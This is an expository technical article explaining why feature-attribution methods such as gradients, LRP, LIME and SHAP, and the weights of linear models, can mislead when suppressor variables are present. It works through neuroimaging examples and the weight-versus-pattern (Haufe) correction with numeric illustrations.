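# Weights, patterns and attribution: why explanations that hold for linear models can mislead for non-linear networks

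## Attribution maps and the questions they are asked to answer

A feature attribution method gives each input feature a score for its part in a machine-learning model's prediction. Features may be the pixels of a photograph, the words of an email or the entries in a patient's record. For images, the scores are usually shown as a heat map over the picture, with high-scoring pixels in a bright colour. Engineers use these maps to debug models, doctors to decide whether to trust a diagnosis, and scientists to look for unknown relations in data. Dozens of methods exist, and they often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

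The complexity of modern networks causes only part of the trouble. People draw wrong conclusions even from the coefficients of linear models, where nobody disputes what the model computes.

### Linear models, neurons and gradients

A linear model multiplies each feature by a coefficient and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_dx_d + b = w^\top x + b.$$

The coefficients form the weight vector $w$ (some papers call it a "filter"), and $b$ is a constant, the bias. Training sets $w$ and $b$ so that $f(x)$ comes close to a target $y$, such as a diagnosis or a price. Because the output is a sum, feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$ to it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) note in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that practitioners regularly inspect these products when debugging linear models.

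A neuron in an artificial network computes the same kind of weighted sum, $z$, and then applies a non-linear function to it. The networks discussed here usually use the rectified linear unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(z, 0)$, which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A deep network arranges neurons in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs to the next. An image classifier outputs one score per class, and $f(x)$ below is the score of the class being explained.

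The gradient of $f$ is the list of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$. Each is the rate at which the output changes when feature $i$ changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a linear model, the gradient is $w$ for every input. For a deep network, it varies with the input, because different inputs switch on different neurons. Backpropagation computes the gradient in one pass from the output back to the input. At each ReLU, this pass leaves the gradient unchanged if $z$ was positive and sets it to zero otherwise.

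### The standard methods

Gradient saliency takes the size of the gradient as the score:

$$s_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) derive the gradient map from the linear case. If the class score is linear, they reason, the size of each weight defines the importance of the corresponding pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear, but near a given image a linear function approximates it, and that function's weights are the gradient. Gradient times input also multiplies by the pixel value, giving the score $x_i\,\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$, which mirrors the linear model's product $w_ix_i$.

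Both methods depend on the slope of $f$ at a single point, which can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the one-input network $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so the only input there is gets no credit for an output that it alone determines. Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline $x'$ (for images often a black picture) and averages the gradient along the straight line between them:

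$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

In the example, with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, which equals the rise in the output. The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

DeConvNet, from Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, and Guided Backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, keep the backward pass but change what happens at a ReLU. Let $z$ be the neuron's weighted sum on the way forward and $R$ the value that reaches it from above on the way back, and let $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not. The value that continues downwards is then

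$$\text{gradient: } R\,\mathbf{1}[z>0], \qquad \text{DeConvNet: } R\,\mathbf{1}[R>0], \qquad \text{Guided: } R\,\mathbf{1}[z>0]\,\mathbf{1}[R>0].$$

Guided Backpropagation thus blocks every negative value during the backward pass and produces much sharper images. But neither modified rule computes a true gradient, as Springenberg and colleagues themselves point out.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) shares out the output instead of differentiating it. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start with a "relevance" of $f(x)$ at the output neuron. Each neuron $k$ then passes its relevance $R_k$ down to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its sum:

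$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the output of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight between $i$ and $k$. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores again add up to the prediction. Practical versions adjust the formula to avoid dividing by zero.

LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no access to the inside of the model. It makes many altered copies of the input by deleting words or greying out patches, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model $g$ to the results:

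$$\hat g = \arg\min_g \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $z$ is an altered copy of the input, $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros that records which parts remain, $\pi_x(z)$ is a weight that is larger for copies closer to the original, and $\Omega$ is a penalty on complicated explanations. Usually $g$ is linear with few non-zero coefficients, and those coefficients are the scores. This kind of $g$ is called a local surrogate, a linear model that approximates a complex one near a single input.

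Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. The players here are the features, and $v(S)$ stands for the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ are present. The score of feature $i$ is its average effect on joining the others, over all orders of arrival:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

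with $N$ the set of all $d$ features. Lundberg and Lee brought this into wide use as SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which treats six earlier methods as members of one additive family. The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. One convention fills the gap with values from reference data regardless of the remaining features, another with values that are typical given those features. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two conventions agree only when the features are statistically independent.

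Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input $(1, 3)$, with a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller value along the whole path from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give each feature one half, because the output is zero when either feature is at its baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues, who report the example, call preferring one answer to the other somewhat subjective.

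### Used by the model, or related to the target

A person looking at a heat map may want to know which inputs the model uses, which is a question about the model's computation. Or they may want to know which inputs are related to the target, which is a question about the data, and its answer doesn't depend on the model. People can easily confuse the two questions, which is harmless in many cases, but the answers differ in some ordinary ones.

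Take a model that has to judge from photographs how light a grey paint sample is. The camera's reading on the sample, $x_1$, is the shade of the paint $y$ plus the brightness of the room $l$. (On a logarithmic scale, light adds in this way.) The reading on the wall behind it, $x_2$, is $l$ alone. Room lighting varies from photograph to photograph and has nothing to do with the paint. The best model is then

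$$f(x) = x_1 - x_2 = (y + l) - l = y.$$

The paint and wall readings might be 7 and 5 under a bright lamp, and 4 and 2 in a dim corner. The model returns 2 both times. Its weights are $1$ and $-1$, so the wall reading affects the output as strongly as the paint reading, even though a person who saw only the wall would learn nothing about the paint.

*Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) divides such data into a signal and a distractor. The signal is the part of the input that carries information about the target, here the contribution of $y$ to the sample's reading. The distractor is structured noise that the model has to cancel to extract the signal, here the room light, which enters both readings. The wall reading is a suppressor, a feature that has no statistical relation to the target but improves prediction because it lets the model cancel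 noise in another feature. Any importance that a method gives to a suppressor is a false-positive attribution. It counts as false if the reader wants to know which features are related to the target, but a bright wall on the heat map is correct if the reader wants to know what goes into the computation.

Suppressors are probably common. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) suggest lighting and weather as possible suppressors in image classification. They also give a medical example, in which a disease may depend on blood pressure but not on age. Because blood pressure normally changes with age, a good model may need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high for that patient.

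Even "use" is less clear than it sounds. If someone repaints the wall, only $x_2$ changes, and the model's answer changes with it. If someone turns up the lamp, both readings change but the answer does not, because the model cancels out the effect of the light. Haufe and colleagues take examples like this as a reason to question the notion of a model "using" a feature. A feature can also be related to the target but unused. For example, a model with access to two identical thermometers may put all its weight on one of them.

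The founding papers switch fairly freely between the two questions. Simonyan and colleagues define a pixel's saliency by its effect on the class score, then add that one can expect the salient pixels to coincide with the object's location. Their result in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest gave this some support. They used colour segmentation to spread the maps over the rest of the object and got an error of 46.4% without any training on object locations. The winner, which was trained on locations, got 29.9%. Saliency evidently contains information about where objects are, although these figures don't separate the map's contribution from the segmentation's.

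LIME's best-known illustration is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor uses the list to decide whether to trust the prediction. The doctor relies on knowing which symptoms go with flu, and so which features are related to the target. This can work well. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a text classifier that separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy, and found that it relied on words such as "Posting". That word occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the model used a word that was related to the target, but only through an accident in how the posts were collected. But suppose a patient's list includes "age" only because the model uses it to correct the blood pressure. The doctor may then reject a sound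 model, or conclude that age is a risk factor. A list of coefficients doesn't show whether a feature is itself related to the target or only corrects another feature. The same ambiguity affects audits for discrimination, since the weight on a protected attribute in a hiring model may either exploit that attribute or remove its influence from other features.

An explanation is faithful if it agrees with what the model computes, whether or not the features are related to the target. Ribeiro and colleagues require an explanation to match the model's behaviour near the input being explained, even if it fails elsewhere. The most common test of faithfulness removes or scrambles the highest-scoring features and measures how far the model's performance drops. Sundararajan and colleagues distrust this test for images because the altered picture may be unlike anything in the training data, and the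 model's score may fall for that reason alone. In the paint example, blanking out the wall makes the model's answers worse, so a map that highlights the wall passes the test. Haufe and colleagues make the same point about suppressors in general. A good faithfulness score is therefore evidence that the model uses the highlighted features, but not that they are related to the target.

### What it means to work for linear models

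Papers on attribution often appeal to linear models as the well-understood case, but draw opposite lessons from them. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, calls every decision of a linear model transparent because feature $i$ contributes $w_ix_i$, and presents LRP as extending that transparency to non-linear models. Kindermans and colleagues claim that DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation and LRP fail to give the correct explanation even for a linear model.

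Both can be right, because "works for linear models" has two senses. The weights describe the computation exactly, in that anyone with $w$, $b$ and $x$ can reproduce the output and split it into its terms, but they don't show where the signal is. For example, a second model with weights $1$ and $-1$ could compute a household's savings as income minus spending, in a population where income and spending are independent. Each feature then carries information about the target. The weight vector is the same as in the paint example, but the second feature has an entirely different role. The two cases differ in how the inputs vary together, which has to be learned from data.

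One line of work therefore corrects the weights by using the covariance of the inputs to turn a weight vector into a pattern, the direction in the data along which the inputs vary with the model's output. For the paint model the pattern is $(1, 0)$, because the sample's reading rises with the output and the wall's does not. Kindermans and colleagues extend this correction to deep networks one neuron at a time, arguing that an explanation method should be reliable for linear models before anyone applies it to larger ones. Researchers disagree about whether their standard of correctness is the right one for attribution.

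The other line of work tests attribution methods on data with known answers. An experimenter builds images or texts in which only certain features carry the class information, trains a model on them, and checks how much importance the method assigns to those features, which serve as the ground-truth explanation. Ordinary photographs have no known ground truth, and human judges are an imperfect substitute because a model may have found a real regularity that no expert knows about. Haufe and colleagues favour benchmarks built from constructed data but regard them as only partial validation, since they can expose a method's failures but cannot cover every real setting.

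## Weights and patterns in a linear model

The covariance correction comes from neuroimaging, where researchers record brain activity through many channels, such as scalp electrodes (EEG) or small volumes of tissue called voxels (functional MRI). They often train a linear classifier to tell two mental states apart and then plot its weights as a map of the brain. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) describes a hypothetical surgeon who uses such a map to decide where to cut. A channel unrelated to the mental state can have a large weight, and a channel that picks it up strongly can have a small one, so the surgeon might remove healthy tissue and miss the right spot.

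### Forward and backward models

A backward model computes the quantity of interest from the data. A forward model describes how the data arise from that quantity. In the paint example, $f(x) = x_1 - x_2$ is a backward model, and the forward model describes how the paint and the lamp together produce the two camera readings. Machine-learning researchers usually call these discriminative and generative models, and neuroimagers usually call them decoding and encoding models.

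For a model with $M$ features and $K$ outputs, the two linear forms are

$$\text{backward: } W^\top x = \hat s, \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } x = A\hat s + \varepsilon.$$

Each output has a weight vector, which is a column of $W$, and a pattern, which is the corresponding column of $A$. The entries of the pattern give how much each feature changes with that output. The remainder $\varepsilon$ is the part of the data that the outputs don't account for. With a single score, $K=1$, and $W$ and $A$ are single columns $w$ and $a$.

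The weight vector $w$ and the pattern $a$ need not look alike. Haufe and colleagues point out that the weights must both amplify the signal and suppress everything else. The pattern itself would be the best choice for amplification alone, but suppression pulls the weights towards a direction perpendicular to the distractor. In the paint example, the lamp adds the same amount to both readings, so the distractor lies along $(1,1)$, and the weight vector $(1,-1)$ is perpendicular to it. Each weight is a single number that combines both effects, so its value doesn't show how much is due to each.

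The pattern follows from the weights in three steps. Suppose that all variables have mean zero (subtracting the averages ensures this), that no output is a linear combination of the others, and that the remainder is uncorrelated with the outputs, so that $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon \hat s^\top] = 0$. Multiplying the forward model by $\hat s^\top$ and averaging over the data gives

$$\mathbb{E}[x\hat s^\top] = A\,\mathbb{E}[\hat s\hat s^\top] + \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon\hat s^\top] = A\,\Sigma_{\hat s},$$

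where $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ is the covariance matrix of the outputs. The backward model gives a second expression for the same average, because $\hat s^\top = x^\top W$:

$$\mathbb{E}[x\hat s^\top] = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]\,W = \Sigma_x W.$$

Setting the two equal and multiplying by the inverse of $\Sigma_{\hat s}$, which exists because the outputs are linearly independent, yields

$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}.$$

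Haufe and colleagues prove that for any $W$, this choice of $A$ leaves a remainder uncorrelated with the outputs, and that no other choice does. The condition on the remainder is therefore not an assumption about the brain, and the formula applies to every linear model, good or bad. However, the formula describes the model's output $\hat s$, which is close to the signal $s$ only if the model is good.

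With one output, the formula reduces to $a_j = \mathrm{Cov}(x_j, \hat s)/\mathrm{Var}(\hat s)$, the slope of the line that best predicts feature $j$ from the output. The divisor is the same for every feature, so people often drop it and report $\Sigma_x w$. Kindermans and colleagues apply the correction to single neurons, and *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) applies it to local surrogates.

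### Two channels with numbers

The simplest example in Haufe and colleagues has the same shape as the paint problem. One channel records the signal plus a distractor, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the distractor: $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$. Let $s$ and $d$ be uncorrelated, with variances 1 and 4. (These variances are chosen for illustration, and the figures that follow from them, here and in the table below, are plain arithmetic and not results from a paper.) The weights $(1,-1)$ recover $s$ perfectly, and

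$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4\\ 4 & 4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ -1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The output has variance 1, so the pattern is $(1,0)$, and the second channel drops out.

Real sensors are noisier. Suppose the second channel records $x_2 = d + e$, where $e$ is independent noise of variance 1. The least-squares weights are then

$$w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x,s) = \frac19\begin{pmatrix} 5 & -4\\ -4 & 5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1\\ 0\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.56\\ -0.44\end{pmatrix}.$$

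The model no longer cancels the distractor completely, because subtracting more of $x_2$ would also add more of $e$. Its output is $0.56s + 0.11d - 0.44e$. Both $d$ and $e$ appear in the second channel and in the output, but their contributions to the covariance between the two, $0.11 \times 4$ and $-0.44 \times 1$, cancel exactly, and $\Sigma_x w$ is again $(1,0)$.

For every least-squares model, the pattern is, up to scale, the covariance of each feature with the target, since $\Sigma_x w = \Sigma_x\Sigma_x^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,s) = \mathrm{Cov}(x,s)$. A suppressor's covariance with the target is zero by definition, so its entry in the pattern is also zero. Anyone who has the target can compute these covariances without training a model, as Haufe and colleagues concede. A least-squares model may predict better than any single channel, but its pattern adds nothing to what testing each channel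 separately would show.

The same holds for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a classifier that is optimal when both classes have bell-shaped distributions with the same covariance. Its pattern is proportional to the difference between the class means. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, the means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the classes differ only in the first channel. The correlation with the class label is 0.83 for that channel and 0.04 for the other. LDA combines the two channels into a score whose correlation with the label is 0.92. The weights are proportional to $(1,2)$ and the pattern to $(1,0)$. The uninformative channel gets twice the weight of the informative one, with the same sign, so a reader can't spot a suppressor by looking for small or negative weights. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and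 colleagues, 2023) works out the general two-feature case. If the noise in the two features has correlation $c$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, the suppressor's weight is $-c\,s_1/s_2$ times that of the informative feature, and its pattern entry is zero for every $c$.

### How a penalty brings the suppressor back

People rarely fit models with many features by plain least squares. They add a penalty on large weights, which keeps the model from fitting accidents in a small sample. Ridge regression minimises the squared error plus $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, and its solution is $w = (\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}\mathrm{Cov}(x,s)$. For the noisy two-channel data and a penalty of $\lambda = 1$,

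$$w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3\\ -0.2\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7\\ 0.2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The second channel again has some importance in the pattern, although it is still unrelated to the signal. The output is now $0.3s + 0.1d - 0.2e$. Its covariance with $x_2$ is $0.1 \times 4 - 0.2 \times 1 = 0.2$, because with the penalty the two terms no longer cancel. The pattern shows which features vary with the model's output, and the second channel does so because it shares noise with that output.

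For any ridge model, $\Sigma_x w = \mathrm{Cov}(x,s) - \lambda w$, so a suppressor's entry in $\Sigma_x w$ is $-\lambda$ times its weight. A stronger penalty makes matters worse:

| Data and fit | Weights $w$ | $\Sigma_x w$ | Correlation of output with $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 = d$, least squares | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1.00 |
| $x_2 = d + e$, least squares | (0.56, −0.44) | (1, 0) | 0.75 |
| $x_2 = d + e$, ridge, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.30, −0.20) | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.73 |
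| $x_2 = d + e$, ridge, $\lambda = 10$ | (0.07, −0.02) | (0.28, 0.19) | 0.56 |

At $\lambda = 10$ the suppressor's weight is about a quarter the size of the other weight, but its pattern entry is two thirds the size of the other entry. As the penalty grows without limit, the weights approach the direction $(1,0)$ and the pattern approaches $(5,4)$. The weight vector then points in the signal's direction, and the correction turns it away. The pattern includes $x_2$ because the output is now a scaled-down copy of $x_1$, and both inputs contain the distractor.

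Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output gives noise channels non-zero entries in the pattern, and they advise researchers to check how accurately the model predicts before interpreting its pattern. Judging by the table, this check seems to be a weak safeguard. Between least squares and $\lambda = 1$, the correlation with the signal falls only from 0.75 to 0.73, which few people would notice, while the suppressor's entry rises from zero to 29% of the other channel's.

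How much this matters in practice depends on how heavy a penalty the data require. Haufe and colleagues simulated 64 channels in an 8-by-8 grid, mixing 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% random noise. The signal was present in two corners of the grid. The distractor overlapped it in one of them and extended into a third corner that had no signal. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each and fitted logistic regression with and without penalties. The weight vectors correlated with the true signal pattern at 0.44 without a penalty, 0.65 with a penalty that favours sparse weights and 0.76 with a ridge-type penalty. All of them had large weights in the third corner. The patterns correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, whichever penalty the model had. With 1,000 samples and a penalty tuned by cross-validation, the leftover noise evidently did little harm.

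Many studies have far more features and relatively fewer samples. Neuroimagers now call the correction the Haufe transformation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, for example, applies it to models that predict behaviour from the connections between 400 brain regions. The paper justifies the transformation with an idealised pair of connections, one containing the behaviour minus noise and the other only the noise. The best weights for predicting the behaviour are equal, but the transformation gives the noise connection a value near zero. However, the study uses kernel ridge regression, a penalised method that doesn't guarantee a value near zero for the noise connection.

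### What the weights and the pattern each leave out

Weights and pattern point the same way when $\Sigma_x w$ is a multiple of $w$. The simplest case is uncorrelated features with equal variances. If the features are uncorrelated but their variances differ, each weight is multiplied by its feature's variance, so the signs and zeros still agree but the sizes do not. The inputs of the savings model are independent, so its weights and pattern agree at least in their signs and zeros. Haufe and colleagues remark that features are hardly ever uncorrelated in real brain recordings, and the same surely goes for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

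When features are correlated, a feature that is related to the target can also get a weight of zero. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) notes that this may happen to a voxel because other voxels suffice, especially under a penalty that favours sparse weights. It can also happen without a penalty. *The right tool for the right question* (2017) gives an example where four variables vary with a stimulus, with slopes of 1, −2, 1 and 2. The least-squares weights for recovering the stimulus from them are ½, 0, 0 and 0. The pattern for least squares is proportional to the slopes, so it has nonzero entries for all four variables, and the largest entries belong to variables with a weight of zero.

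So the pattern describes the data and can badly misrepresent the model. In the two-channel example, the pattern is zero on $x_2$ even though the model uses $x_2$. Someone who reads only the pattern might remove the second sensor to save money. The best linear model explains 20% of the variance of $s$ without that sensor, 56% with the noisy version of it, and 100% with the clean version. An engineer who needs to know what would happen if a sensor failed should therefore look at the weights. Anyone who also has the covariance matrix $\Sigma_x$ can convert a pattern back into weights, but a published map usually comes without it.

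### Limits on causal readings

The surgeon's question is causal. Would removing a brain region that appears in the pattern for a movement make the patient lose that movement? *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out when such conclusions follow. It considers whether a feature on its own varies with the experimental condition, which an encoding model tests, and whether the feature still helps predict the condition when all the other features are available, which a decoding model tests. It also distinguishes experiments in which the condition is a stimulus that precedes the brain activity from those in which the condition is a response that follows the activity.

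| Varies with the condition by itself | Helps prediction given the other features | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | effect of the stimulus | possible cause of the response |
| yes | no | indirect effect | not a direct cause |
| no | yes | context | context |
| no | no | neither effect nor context | neither cause nor context |

If an experimenter randomises a stimulus, any feature that varies with it must be an effect of it. Experimenters can't randomise a response, so a feature that varies with the response may not cause it. Suppose activity in region 1 triggers a movement and also drives region 2. Region 2 then varies with the movement and appears in the pattern, although silencing it would leave the movement intact. The surgeon can therefore use a pattern to rule regions out, but not to show that a region is needed.

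A suppressor falls into the row marked "context". Weichwald and colleagues prefer this word to "confound", the usual term in earlier neuroimaging papers, because such a feature carries useful information about the state of the brain. They also see the difference between encoding and decoding models as useful, because using both can reveal what neither does alone. For example, a feature that varies with a stimulus but adds nothing to the prediction can only be an indirect effect.

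They tried this on EEG recordings from 17 men who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The strength of the alpha rhythm varied with the instruction in all six brain components they examined. Only two components, one over sensorimotor areas and one over visual areas, helped to predict the instruction once the other components were taken into account, so they concluded that the other four respond to it only indirectly. This conclusion is fragile because it relies on treating a failure to detect an effect as evidence of no effect. One of the four components had a p-value of 0.126, just above their 0.10 threshold for calling a component irrelevant, and the classifier's accuracy ranged from 53% to 84% across subjects.

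The covariance formula makes the same kind of analysis easier for linear models, because one trained model provides both weights and a pattern. But covariance detects only linear relations. If a feature equals $s^2$ and $s$ is symmetric around zero, the feature depends entirely on $s$ but has zero covariance with it. Weichwald and colleagues therefore accept this method only for jointly Gaussian variables, where zero covariance implies independence.

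### How often large weights mislead

The examples so far were designed to make the problem visible, so they don't show that misleading weights are common. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, object that the cases in Haufe and colleagues' paper all have weak signals, and they tested a wider range. They took a five-minute recording from electrodes implanted in the brain of one epilepsy patient, with 38 usable channels. The patient was at rest, so they could randomly label stretches of the recording as condition A or B. After cleaning, 60 trials of A and 56 of B remained. They then added an artificial signal to selected channels in the A trials, so the noise was real but they knew which channels carried the signal. They varied the number of channels with signal from 2 to 38, and the strength of the signal from 1 to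 8 times the standard deviation of the average B trace.

They trained a support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, and a sparse method called multiple kernel learning (MKL), which favors using few channels. The SVM classified perfectly in 38% of the combinations and MKL in 50%. The weights of both models ranked some channels without signal highly, but only when the signal was weak, and in most cases these false positives seldom reached the top ten. MKL produced fewer of them than the SVM. Separate tests on each channel found all the signal channels in 60% of the combinations, but also produced false positives when the signal was more than 4 times the noise. A pattern estimated from a limited number of trials would presumably produce similar errors, because it depends on the same channel-by-channel relations.

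This is good evidence that a weight map can be roughly right, but the test conditions were fairly favourable. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda placed the signals without regard to the position of the channels, and they acknowledge that they didn't vary how strongly the channels' noise was correlated. That correlation gives a suppressor its weight. They added no distractor of their own, whereas the distractor in the 64-channel simulation was six times the size of the signal. The top-ten measure is also lenient when many channels carry signal, because few channels without signal are left to enter the top ten. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that real recordings of this kind are often sparse, with 2% to 20% of channels responding to a given condition.

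The benefit of a strong signal may also depend on the type of classifier. When two classes are already far apart, an SVM gains little by cancelling noise, so its weights stay close to the difference between the class means. In the noisy two-channel example, by contrast, the least-squares weights keep the ratio 5 to −4 however large the variance of $s$ becomes. Many popular attribution methods do poorly on linear data with deliberately added suppressors, as in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021).

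Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda admit that researchers can't easily tell whether a real dataset is one of the favourable cases. They suggest comparing the weights with the results of separate tests on each channel, and comparing the accuracy of a sparse model with that of one whose weights are spread widely.

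## What standard attribution methods return for a linear model

People usually try to explain neural networks with standard attribution methods rather than by computing patterns. On a linear model, each method reduces to a formula simple enough to check by hand.

### One input, several answers

The toy model in Kindermans and colleagues is the paint problem in other symbols. Each input is

$$x = a_s\,y + a_d\,\varepsilon, \qquad a_s = (1,0), \quad a_d = (1,1),$$

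where $y$ is the target, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $a_s$ is the direction of the signal and $a_d$ that of the distractor. The weights $(1,-1)$ recover $y$ exactly. If $y = 0.5$ and the noise is 2, the input is $(2.5, 2)$. If $y$ is again 0.5 but the noise is −3, the input is $(-2.5, -3)$. The formulas below come from Kindermans and colleagues, and the scores are plain arithmetic. The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry, and $a$ is the pattern, here $(1,0)$.

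| Method | Formula | Scores, noise 2 | Scores, noise −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, DeConvNet, Guided Backpropagation | $w$ | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Basic LRP | $w \odot x$ | (2.5, −2) | (−2.5, 3) |
| Squared-weight rule | $(w \odot w)\,y / w^\top w$ | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Pattern-based attribution | $(w \odot a)\,y$ | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |

DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation differ from the gradient only at ReLUs, and a linear model has none, so all three methods return the weights. The weights correctly describe how the model extracts $y$, and Kindermans and colleagues accept this. They object to DeConvNet and Guided Backpropagation because researchers use these methods to picture the signal a neuron has detected. Here the signal lies along $(1,0)$, so the weights $(1,-1)$ are a poor picture of it.

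The weights also change when only the noise changes. If the lamp affected the sample's reading twice as much as the wall's, the distractor would lie along $(2,1)$, and the weights would have to be $(1,-2)$ to cancel it, even though the signal would still lie along $(1,0)$. With the original distractor and a signal along $(1, 0.5)$, the weights are $(2,-2)$, which have the same direction as the original weights but are twice as long. In this two-feature problem, the direction of the weights depends entirely on the distractor.

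Basic LRP multiplies each weight by its input. When the noise is 2, the scores are $(0.5, 0)$ from the signal plus $(2, -2)$ from the distractor. The 2 and the −2 cancel when the model adds up the weighted inputs, but a heat map shows them in separate places. Kindermans and colleagues say these distractor scores make LRP maps look noisy. When the noise changes to −3, both total scores change sign, although the paint and the prediction stay the same. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros gives the same scores as LRP, because the gradient is constant along the path.

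The other two methods are easiest to understand through deep Taylor decomposition, a generalisation of LRP. It chooses a reference input $x_0$ for which the model's output is zero and, for a linear model, gives feature $i$ the score $w_i(x_i - x_{0,i})$. Setting $x_0 = (0,0)$ gives basic LRP. The squared-weight rule uses the closest input with zero output, which for $(2.5, 2)$ is $(2.25, 2.25)$. Subtracting this reference from the input gives $(0.25, -0.25)$, and multiplying by the weights gives the sample's reading and the wall's reading a score of 0.25 each. In effect, the rule assumes that the signal lies along the weight vector. Pattern-based attribution uses $x_0 = (2,2)$, the readings the same lamp would produce without any contribution from the paint, so the sample's reading receives the whole 0.5.

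The scores add up to the output for all three reference inputs, so completeness can't be used to choose between them. Kindermans and colleagues point out that infinitely many rules have this property. The reference $(2.5, 2.5)$, for example, gives $(0, 0.5)$, which puts all the credit on the channel that contains only noise. Choosing $(2,2)$ requires knowing what the distractor looks like, and that has to come from data. Even then, the resulting scores $(0.5, 0)$ are correct only if one has decided to credit only the signal. Kindermans and colleagues assume this from the start and don't derive it from anything the model does.

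### Correlated noise in two features

Wilming and colleagues analysed more than a dozen methods in a similar way on their two-feature problem, in which the first feature is the class label (1 or −1) plus noise and the second is noise alone. As before, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the standard deviations of the noise in the two features, and $c$ is the correlation between the two noise terms. The best classifier has weights $w_1 = \alpha$ and $w_2 = -\alpha\,c\,s_1/s_2$, where $\alpha$ scales the weight vector to length 1, so the second feature is a suppressor whenever $c$ is not zero.

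Methods that work from the model alone all give the suppressor some attribution. The gradient is $w$, and LIME's coefficients are approximately proportional to $w$. LRP, Integrated Gradients and the common version of SHAP multiply the weight by the feature's value or by its distance from a baseline. A counterfactual explanation looks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision. That change involves both features, including the suppressor, because the shortest path to the decision boundary runs along the weight vector.

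Faithfulness tests also favour the suppressor, as they do with the wall in the paint example. A simple version of the test sets a feature's weight to zero and records how much the squared error rises. Permutation importance instead shuffles the feature's values across examples, which breaks its connection with the other features. For the suppressor, Wilming and colleagues find that the error rises by

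$$\text{deletion: } \alpha^2c^2s_1^2, \qquad\qquad \text{shuffling: } 2\,\alpha^2c^2s_1^2.$$

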